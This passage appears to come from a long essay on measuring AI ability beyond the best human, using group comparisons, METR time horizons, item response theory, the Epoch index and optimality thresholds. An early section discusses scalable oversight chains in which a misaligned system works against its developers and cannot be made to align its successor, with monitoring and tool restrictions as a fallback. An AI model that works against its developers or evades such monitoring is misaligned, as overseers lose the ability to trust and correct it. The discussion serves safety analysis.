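A defender of the framework could reply that the plan doesn't really use the levels. Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 only to illustrate the kind of system they had in mind. Even Level 4 sets no upper limit on ability, since a system at that level must match the 99th percentile on a wide range of tasks but could be far above every human on some of them. The plan would have the same scope if Morris and colleagues had never published their levels. But that also means the levels helped little where the plan most needed a measure of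 ability.

A better defence of waiting rests on an assumption made by Shah and colleagues, that AI ability will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Researchers should then see new risks coming in time to study them, and can draw finer levels when they have systems to compare. But Shah and colleagues also think AI could speed up AI research so much that people would have very little calendar time to react. People would have to notice a system going from moderately stronger than humans to much stronger as it happened. A rating that stayed at Level 5 throughout would give them no warning, so it would be much safer to work out a measure beforehand.

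### Distance from people and distance from the overseer

More levels above human ability would solve only part of the problem, because the overseer may be an AI system or a person aided by one. Shah and colleagues expect that if anyone develops superintelligence, AI systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. Each generation of aligned systems, which pursue the goals their developers intend, would help align the next. The relevant gap in ability at each step is between a new system and the older systems that check it.

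Elo ratings show how a program can be far stronger than the best human but only slightly stronger than its checker. Suppose a chess player, human or machine, can reliably check the moves of a program rated up to 200 points higher. The best human checks a program 200 points stronger, that program checks one another 200 points stronger, and so on. After five steps, the newest program is 1,000 points above the best human and should score about 99.7 percent against that person, but it is only 200 points above its checker. Real oversight is much harder, partly because a chess program has no reason to mislead its checker.

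The chain also fails if any system in it is working against its developers. Shah and colleagues' second line of defence includes monitoring such a system and restricting its access to tools and data. They point out that this can at best prevent a misaligned system from causing severe harm. It can't make the system do its best to align its successor, and people may find it hard to tell whether the resulting research is good. The distance from human ability therefore still matters with AI overseers, because people have to decide whether to trust the first system in the chain and, in the version with two competing copies, which copy is right.

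On balance, a single tier is enough for the framework's original purpose, and tests of specific capabilities are a better guide to specific dangers. Claims about oversight, however, need at least a distinction between slightly and greatly superhuman systems. Shah and colleagues don't put a number on "moderately stronger", so nobody yet knows where that line should go. Finding it would take experiments in which overseers try to catch the errors of increasingly capable systems, along with a measure of how much more capable each system is than its overseer.

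## Can the superhuman tier be divided by comparing AI with groups of humans?

An AI system that outperforms every individual may still lose to ten people working together. An evaluator can therefore compare such a system with a team, a company or a whole research field, and make the comparison harder by adding people or giving them more time. This separates some systems that the framework places together in Level 5, but the largest groups can't be assembled, and on many tasks extra people hardly help.

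### More time and more people

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale based on human working time in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A *t*-AGI is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The time limit does not apply to the system.

| Time for the experts | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
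| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| 1 day | reviewing a scientific paper, developing a new app |
| 1 month | founding a startup, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | almost everything |

Ngo thought in 2023 that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. He chose time as the scale because he considers it very hard to keep a long piece of work coherent. People struggle with this too, but for a language model, longer tasks are also harder because they move further from the situations it was trained on.

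Ngo expects a system that handles long tasks to be far better than any human at short ones. To describe such systems, he defines a (*t*,*n*)-AGI as one that beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. With *n* = 1, this is roughly the framework's Superhuman tier for tasks of that length. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year.

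The time scale stops at a year because Ngo believes that longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be split into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. One commenter objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. Another pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten, using intuitions built up over many years, could give instant answers about string theory that no AI of the time could match. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to choose questions to suit what one expert had studied. That is a reasonable rule for a test, but *t* still counts only the time people spend on the task and leaves out their years of training.

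### A research field with the technology of 2010

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single task for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The ASI must do this on virtually all tasks, and faster than the experts, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. The group of experts is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation.

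Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a corporation is a fairer comparison for it than one person.

Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would keep rising if the experts had the latest tools. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and let it do the task, and no system could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough to build an ASI starting from 2010 technology, and sixteen years of AI research since then have not produced one.

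The limit applies to the people but not to the AI, which may have learned from everything published since 2010. A 2026 system could therefore beat the group at proving a theorem only because a mathematician published a proof in 2015. An evaluator could avoid this by using only problems that are still unsolved, but then it would be hard to know how the experts would have done.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no fixed date. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. They rejected this definition partly because it is easy to misread, since someone would still have to direct an ASI towards results that people find worthwhile, even if people could add nothing to its thinking. The definition also sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people might still improve a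 system's results long after it could beat them on its own.

The rejected definition is practical to test because an evaluator can run the same system with and without human help. But the test is uninformative on easy tasks. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing from a human partner, but it isn't superhuman. The definition also gives only one threshold, so it can't distinguish between two systems that both pass it.

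### A ladder of groups

If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition put 300,000 person-years into each task. In Ngo's description of superintelligence, humanity puts in 8 billion person-years, about 27,000 times as many.

There is also a useful dividing point much lower on the scale. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts and can learn new skills. Aguirre notes that no human has this kind of intelligence, since it is what a large collection of top experts would have if someone could combine them. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise.

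A full AGI could outperform every individual human through breadth alone. GPT-6 Astra did this on the 50 physics problems without surpassing the leading expert in any speciality. A team with a leading specialist in each field could still match such an AGI. Genewein and colleagues accept that expert-level skill across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it would not meet their own bar.

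The ladder below puts these points in order. The 50 specialists and the one-year limits on the first two rungs are only illustrative.

| Rung | A system on this rung outperforms | Person-years per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any one person working for a year | 1 |
| 2 | a team of 50, with a leading specialist in each relevant subject, working for a year | 50 |
| 3 | 30,000 experts working for ten years with 2010 technology (Genewein and colleagues' ASI) | 300,000 |
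| 4 | all 8 billion people working for a year (Ngo's picture of superintelligence) | 8 billion |

Aguirre's full AGI would be above rung 1 but could fall just short of rung 2, since it might only equal the specialists. The distinction between these rungs is probably the most useful on the ladder, because evaluators can test it and it separates a system that knows many fields from one that is ahead in all of them.

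Rung 4, all of humanity working for one year, is not always harder to beat than rung 3, a group of 30,000 working for ten years. Some tasks consist of a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, so more people can't always make up for having less time. For the same reason, an AI that beats 100 people working for a year may not beat ten people working for ten years, although both groups put in 100 person-years. One comparison is certain to be at least as hard as another only if its group has at least as many people, at least as much time and equally good tools.

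### When more people don't help

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. Kasparov won. The group's size did not make up for its members' weaker play or the difficulty of planning by vote. A program that could beat that group might still have lost to Kasparov.

Genewein and colleagues deal with this by imagining the best result that a well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. A chess group that included Kasparov could let him choose the moves. But this makes the comparison more hypothetical, because real groups waste effort and disagree, and nobody knows how well 30,000 perfectly coordinated experts would do.

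An ideally coordinated group of chess players can check more variations than one player can, but it probably can't play much better than its best member. Stockfish would surely beat all of humanity, as would many weaker programs, so they would all be on the top rung. If the people had 2010 technology, they could use that year's chess programs, which already beat every human, so the contest would be mainly between two generations of software.

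The benefit of extra people depends on how much of a task they can share. Suppose that a share *s* of the work has to be done in sequence by one person, and that *n* people can divide the rest perfectly. Compared with one person, the group finishes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that run on many processors. If *s* is 5 percent, ten people finish about seven times as fast as one, 100 people about 17 times, 30,000 people 19.99 times and 8 billion people 20 times. A system that works 21 times as fast as one person, at the same quality, would therefore finish before a group of any size.

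Large groups have a much bigger advantage when success depends on one person having the right idea. Suppose each person-year of independent work has a one in a million chance of producing it. The 50 person-years of rung 2 would almost certainly fail, the 300,000 of rung 3 would succeed about 26 percent of the time, and the 8 billion of rung 4 would be practically certain to succeed. So matching the same number of person-years can be very demanding on one task and hardly more difficult than matching a small team on another.

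The upper rungs are also impossible to test directly. At $100,000 a year per expert, the group on rung 3 would cost $30 billion for a single task, and the definition requires a comparison on virtually all tasks. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010.

The historical record is a rough substitute. If 1,000 mathematicians had worked full-time on the Riemann hypothesis for all 167 years, which is surely an overestimate, the total would be 167,000 person-years, about half the amount on rung 3. Most of them had worse tools than were available in 2010. But they did not work as one coordinated group, and Claude had their published mathematics and Alpöge's guidance, so the proof is only weak evidence of how Claude would compare with an organised research field.

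### Measuring tasks by human working time

Comparisons with one expert over hours or days are much easier to run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in units of human working time. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the system a 50 percent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

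OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that paper, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By early 2026, the best models were near the limit of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

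On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

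A working week is about 0.02 person-years, so even rung 1 is 50 times as long. If the doubling continued at the same rate, horizons would reach a working year in about 20 months. But equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has measured how difficulty changes between a week and a year, and the factor of 27,000 between rungs 3 and 4 may not reflect how much harder rung 4 is.

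A horizon of one week also doesn't make a system a 1-week AGI in Ngo's sense. The horizon requires success only half the time, mostly on software tasks that a computer can score, while a 1-week AGI must beat most experts at most cognitive tasks. METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgement, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came close to the required standard.

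Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real tasks at 80 percent success, and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

METR's time horizon also can't be extended to groups by adding up hours, because METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Extra people tend to help least on the tasks that qualify as long, so a horizon of 300,000 years would not mean the same thing as beating 30,000 people who each have ten years.

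### Systems that succeed at every length

AI systems have a time horizon only because they fail more often on longer tasks. METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, fall by a fixed amount each time the task becomes ten times longer. The table shows four hypothetical systems that each succeed on 90 percent of one-hour tasks.

| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | Success on 1,000-hour tasks | 50 percent time horizon |
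|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 157 hours |
| 0.5 | 67% | about 25,000 hours (12 working years) |
| 0.1 | 87% | far longer than the age of the universe |
| 0 | 90% | none |

The third and fourth systems are almost equally good at any task a person could finish in a lifetime, yet the third has an absurdly long horizon and the fourth has none, because its success curve never falls to 50 percent. A system that succeeded on 99.9 percent of tasks at every length would also have no horizon, so it would look the same as the fourth. Evaluators could separate the two by setting the threshold at 99 percent success instead of 50. METR considers that impractical for now because it would require many more tasks, and it would still not separate two systems that never fail.

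The same thing happens sooner if the standard is human performance instead of a fixed success rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the people who attempted METR's tasks. If a model is ahead on short tasks and its success falls no faster with length than people's does, it stays ahead at every length. A commenter on another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, thought that Claude 4.5's rate of decline had "basically" caught up with the human rate. The figure in that title, about 845,000 years, shows how unstable the calculation becomes and is not a plausible estimate of what the model could do.

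The human times are also less reliable for longer tasks. METR usually averages the times of successful attempts only, and it estimates the time for tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The rate of progress is therefore more certain than the level any system has reached.

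When no person or group has ever solved a problem, no one can measure how long people would need to solve it. The work people have already put in sets only a lower limit. A system that solves the problem might have saved them one more year of work or 10,000, and comparing it with groups of humans can't show which.

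## Can the superhuman tier be divided by measured distance above the best human?

The superhuman tier could also be divided by how far a system is above the best individual, using the differences among people as the unit. If the best chess player is 300 rating points above a typical grandmaster, a program 600 points above the best player is two such gaps ahead. This scale has no upper limit, but the result depends heavily on which people are compared to define the unit and how evaluators measure skill.

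### Twice the gap between the best person and the median

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines superintelligence in this way. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the group's scenario *AI 2027*, start from an AI that can do the job of the best human researcher at an AI company. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is further ahead, by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one. They define ASI similarly, but for every cognitive task. If *B* is the best person's skill and *M* is the median person's, the threshold is

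*B* + 2(*B* − *M*) = 3*B* − 2*M*

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, kept the factor of two but changed much of the rest.

| | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit for the gap | logarithm of skill | standard deviations, calculated from percentiles |
| Median for the AI researcher | researchers at the AI company | the same |
| Speed and numbers | 30 times as fast as the best researchers, and 30 times as many copies | no fixed multiple, but a limit on computing power |
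| Median for ASI | professionals across the whole field | what the median would be if everyone who took the SAT trained for the job |
| Tasks for ASI | every cognitive task | virtually all, tested by 95 percent of remote jobs in the US |

The SAT is an American college admissions test. The group uses people who take it because professions differ in size and average skill, so the gap between the median member and the best may be much smaller in one profession than in another. Imagining the same SAT takers trained for every job removes that difference. But nobody has trained millions of SAT takers as surgeons or translators, so an evaluator would have to guess how good the median trainee would be.

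### The choice of people: a chess example

Chess ratings show how much the choice of median matters. Magnus Carlsen led the world list in December 2026 with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). ChessBase's *Chess Statistics Today* puts the number of grandmasters at 1,730 to 1,800, of whom 700 to 1,000 are active and rated above the grandmaster threshold of 2500. That is roughly half, so the median grandmaster is probably near 2500. The example below assumes a median of 1600 for club players.

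| People who set the median | Median rating | Gap to Carlsen | Threshold | Stockfish 17.1 (3792) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2500 | 304 | 3412 | passes by 380 |
| Club players | 1600 | 1,204 | 5212 | falls short by 1,420 |

The grandmasters resemble the staff of a leading AI company, which hires for skill, while the club players are more like everyone in a field. Stockfish is therefore superintelligent at chess by one standard and far from it by the other. Against a program rated 5212, Stockfish would draw only about one game in 1,800.

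These comparisons are approximate because Stockfish 17.1's rating of 3792 comes from CCRL's separate pool of programs. Stockfish 17.1 would still pass the lower threshold unless its rating were at least 380 points too high on the human scale. In September, Banks rated its successor, Stockfish 18, at 3829 and 4093 on lists for two forms of chess with shuffled starting positions. All three ratings are between the thresholds.

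The thresholds also move with the best player's form. Each rating point that Carlsen loses lowers both thresholds by three points, because *B* counts three times in the formula. He lost almost 20 points at one event in Budapest, which lowered the thresholds by nearly 60 although no program had improved.

### The choice of scale: an output example

Many skills have no rating, so an evaluator might measure output instead. Suppose the median researcher produces one useful result a year and the best produces ten. On a linear scale the gap is nine results, so a threshold set twice that gap above the best researcher is 10 + 18 = 28 results a year. On a logarithmic scale the gap is a factor of ten and twice the gap is a factor of 100, so the threshold is 1,000 results a year.

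Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the logarithmic scale, but they also describe the AI as two doublings further above the best researcher than the best is above the median, which gives a different answer. The best researcher is a factor of ten above the median, so the AI must be a factor of 40 above the best, which gives 400 results a year.

| Best person's output (median = 1) | Threshold, linear scale | Threshold, logarithmic scale | Threshold, two extra doublings |
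|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,000 | 400 |

The two logarithmic versions agree only when the best person is four times as productive as the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the rule to skill at cognitive tasks rather than to productivity, which also depends on computing power. Skill, unlike results per year, has no natural unit, so the choice of scale is harder to settle.

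The December model avoids choosing between the two scales by using percentiles. The AI Futures Project imagines an endless population produced by the same process as the real group, such as researchers sampled from parallel Earths. An evaluator finds the AI's percentile in this population and converts it to standard deviations as if the skill followed a bell curve. On this scale, a superintelligent AI researcher must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the best human.

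Under this method, the scale depends on the distribution of human skill. The threshold in the example is 28 if output follows a bell curve and 1,000 if the logarithm of output does. Heavy-tailed skills produce much larger numbers. In the earlier Pareto example, where the best person in a thousand scores 32, the threshold is 92 under the linear rule, about 16,000 under the logarithmic rule and about 10 billion under the December rule.

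The imaginary population also gives meaning to percentiles above the best living person, but nobody can observe them. The best of 1,000 researchers is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the threshold is about 9.3 standard deviations above it. On a bell curve, only about one researcher in 10²⁰ is that good. Nobody could test that many researchers, so in practice an evaluator would have to assume the shape of the curve.

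### Putting systems and questions on one scale

Item response theory offers a more practical way to measure distance, because it uses answers to real questions instead of a system's rank among people. In a common version, a test-taker's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured in the same units. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50 percent. The slope *a* shows how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones, and exp is the exponential function. Replacing the difficulty with an opponent's rating gives the Elo formula in different units.

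The evaluator begins with a record of who answered which questions correctly. A computer then adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted chances fit the record as closely as possible. Test-takers don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as their sets of questions overlap enough.

The invented example below uses a slope of 1 and shows how the method can separate two systems that both outperform every human.

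| Question difficulty | Best human (ability 3) | System A (ability 5) | System B (ability 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 12% | 50% | 95% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 2% | 27% |

Both systems are at the 100th percentile, but B is five units above the best human and A is only two. If the median human has an ability of 0, the threshold for twice the human gap is 9, and neither system reaches it. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary but don't affect this result, because the rule compares one gap with another. The evaluator must still give people and AI systems some of the same questions.

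### Epoch AI's capabilities index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks. A model's predicted score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope for that benchmark. They used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Because some models were tested on more than one benchmark, they could link the benchmarks and compare models that had no benchmark in common.

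The method uses average scores rather than answers to individual questions, so it is not full item response theory. As a result, Ho and colleagues point out, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count roughly twice as much, even though nobody had collected any new information.

Epoch AI publishes updated results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no maximum, and its scores are calculated relative to two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for some of the models that led at their release, up to summer 2026.

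| Model | Released | Score | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

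The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, or five to six months of progress at that rate. The index can therefore show that Fable 5 is well ahead of GPT-5, but not that it is ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

Other data support the order of the models. *Messier* (2026) applied a simpler form of item response theory, with the same slope for every question, to a separate set of results from AI agents. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's, where 1 would mean an identical order. This comparison did not test whether the distances between models are right.

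The distances here also depend on the choice of scale. According to Epoch AI, a rise on the index from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but other measures of ability need not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Suppose that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands in for the median person and GPT-5 for the best. They are 20 points apart on the index, which puts the threshold at 190. Those 20 points correspond to four doublings of time horizon, so GPT-5's horizon is 16 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon is one unit, the gap is 15 units and the threshold is 16 + 30 = 46 units, or about 158 on the index. Claude Fable 5 passes the threshold set in hours but falls far short of the one set in index points.

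The index also covers only AI models, so it can show how far apart two models are but not how far either is above the best human. To measure that distance, evaluators would have to give the same benchmarks to people, including the best experts in each subject.

### Questions hard enough for superhuman systems

A scale without a maximum is useful only up to the difficulty of the available questions. If a system answers them all correctly, its score sets no upper limit on its ability, just as winning every game of a chess match sets no upper limit on how much stronger the winner is. For its single-subject ability indexes, Epoch requires a model to score between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks in the subject, because scores near 0 or 100 percent give little information.

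The leading models quickly exceed that range. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Latent Space gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 97.6 percent, which would mean it missed only one of the 41 problems in that tier that Epoch keeps private.

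Astra missed one of 41 problems, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 87 to 99.9 percent. If the problems were equally difficult and had a slope of 1, Astra's ability could be anywhere from 1.9 to 7.4 units above their difficulty. The ability range for a model that solved 20 of the 41 would be about a quarter as wide.

Unsolved problems are harder questions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none.

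Astra's scores on the two FrontierMath tests are both near the ends of the range, where scores are least informative about its ability. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the Erdős problems, but 172 attempts at most of the others all failed. Those failures show that the remaining problems are hard for Astra, but not how hard. Ho and colleagues found the same difficulty with the newest benchmarks in their data and thought their method probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks were.

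The Erdős test also can't measure Astra's lead over people. No mathematician had solved any of the problems when Epoch chose them, so the best mathematician and a beginner would both have scored zero. Many people also had years to work on the problems, while each model had three days. Linking the human range to problems like these would require a series of easier tests, each with enough questions that some people or systems get right and others get wrong.

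Unsolved problems are also hard to reuse. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended, so each published solution can shrink the test for later models.

### Answers that someone can check

Experts make mistakes even on questions they write themselves. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking the answers takes a lot of expert time. Theoretical physicists also had to correct some of their own solutions after GPT-6 Astra's answers differed from theirs.

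Errors in the answer key cap a scale that is supposed to have no upper limit. If 5 percent of the key is wrong and the slope is 1, the formula places a system that answers every question correctly only 2.9 units above the difficulty of the questions, however capable it is. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* also warns that flawed benchmarks can penalise better models and promote worse ones.

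The Erdős test needs no answer key because it requires each proof to be written in Lean. This makes the results more reliable, but the model must also translate its proof. When an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points, its written proof was 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. A model could find a correct proof and still fail the test because the money ran out before the translation was finished. Most other subjects have no equivalent of Lean.

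### One number for a jagged system

Giving a system a single ability score means assuming that a system that is better at one kind of question tends to be better at the others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true of AI models, but their single score still predicted most benchmark results fairly well. The exceptions followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, and Gemini models doing better than predicted on the image benchmark.

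The assumption may be getting weaker. Krakauer found that a single general factor could explain 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The two groups had only eight and four models, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

A single general score can't measure how far a narrow system exceeds the best human. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index even if they are very capable in their own field. Stockfish can't answer questions about law or biology, so no general score could reflect its lead at chess. Averages also hide uneven abilities. A system with an ability of 8 in mathematics and 2 in planning has the same average as one with 5 in both, but the best human, with 3 in each, would beat only the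 first system at planning.

The questions that are hard for people may also differ from those that are hard for AI systems. A puzzle that is easy for most people but difficult for AI has no single difficulty, and adding more such puzzles to a test would reduce the AI's measured lead over people. Evaluators can limit this problem by using a separate scale for each ability, as Epoch does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To apply the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI, they would need such a scale for virtually every cognitive task, and would have to place both the best human and the median professional on it.

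## Can the superhuman tier be divided by closeness to the best possible performance?

If evaluators know the best possible result on a task, they can measure how far a superhuman system falls short of it. This method doesn't require larger groups of people or a unit based on human differences, because it compares the system with a limit rather than with human ability. It works for a few simple games. Theorists have also defined a limit for general ability, but nobody can calculate it.

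### Thresholds for a single task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, proposed a series of thresholds for an AI system's skill in one domain. They appear in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Four of the thresholds are above the best human's skill.

| Threshold | Meaning | Example | What overseers should expect |
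|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | always wins against people | chess programs in 2006 | strategies they can't foresee, and success at things people find impossible |
| Efficient | human advice adds nothing | chess programs around 2016 | the system notices every opportunity that they notice |
| Strongly superhuman | far better than people, sometimes for reasons they don't understand | Go programs in 2017, which showed the first signs | the system may act before they can react, or win from a much worse position |
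| Optimal | nothing could do better | checkers programs in 2007 | no later system can do better at this task |

Arbital mentions a similar list in another online encyclopedia, which runs from "sub-human" to "optimal" and has only two categories above the best human. Yudkowsky's additions are useful because the gap between beating everyone and playing perfectly can be large. People are also poor judges of how much better than them it is possible to be. Arbital quotes a Go player as saying that strong players had thought they were "one or two stones below God", meaning they would need a handicap of that size against a perfect player. After playing AlphaGo, they thought the gap was three or four stones.

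The four thresholds don't form a strict order. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is optimal but not superhuman, because people can play perfectly too. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient if it still makes mistakes that people can see, as KataGo did.

Arbital's *Superintelligent* requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, so optimal play is enough in simple games. This improves on the 2023 framework, in which a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't reach Level 5 at that game. The article also separates weakly superhuman systems, which beat all humans most of the time, from strongly superhuman ones, which are better "by a significant margin", but it gives no figure for the margin.

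### What it means for human advice to add nothing

Efficiency is the single-domain version of the "human obsolescence" definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues rejected. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it more strictly. A system is efficient relative to a person if it never makes an error that the person could systematically predict. The article compares this to stock prices, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 percent too high.

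Two Arbital articles make claims about chess that seem to conflict but can both be right. One puts the best programs of 2016 at about the efficient level, with a note asking readers for evidence. The other denies that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. Suppose a grandmaster disagrees with a program about 20 moves and is right about five of them. The program has made five real errors, but following the grandmaster's advice every time would replace 15 good moves with worse ones. The advice is useful only if the grandmaster can tell which five objections are correct.

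When a system is efficient, overseers who overrule its choice of strategy will usually make it less successful at its own goals. But even if they can't improve on any of its plans, they may still be able to see that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

One reader objected in a comment below the article that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, because a system that is better in only some ways could already be dangerous. The reply was that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but is useful as a quick answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI to follow a plan that a person can easily improve. Efficiency is a clear line to draw within the superhuman tier, though serious risks could arise well before a system crosses it.

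### A score for general ability

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extend the idea of a limit from single tasks to general intelligence. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best long-run strategy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. An agent that is wrong half the time can therefore be optimal. To judge from an error rate how close a system is to the limit, an evaluator has to know how many of the errors were avoidable.

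The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π)

- Υ(π) is the score of the agent, π.
- Σ means a sum over every environment, μ, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
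- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

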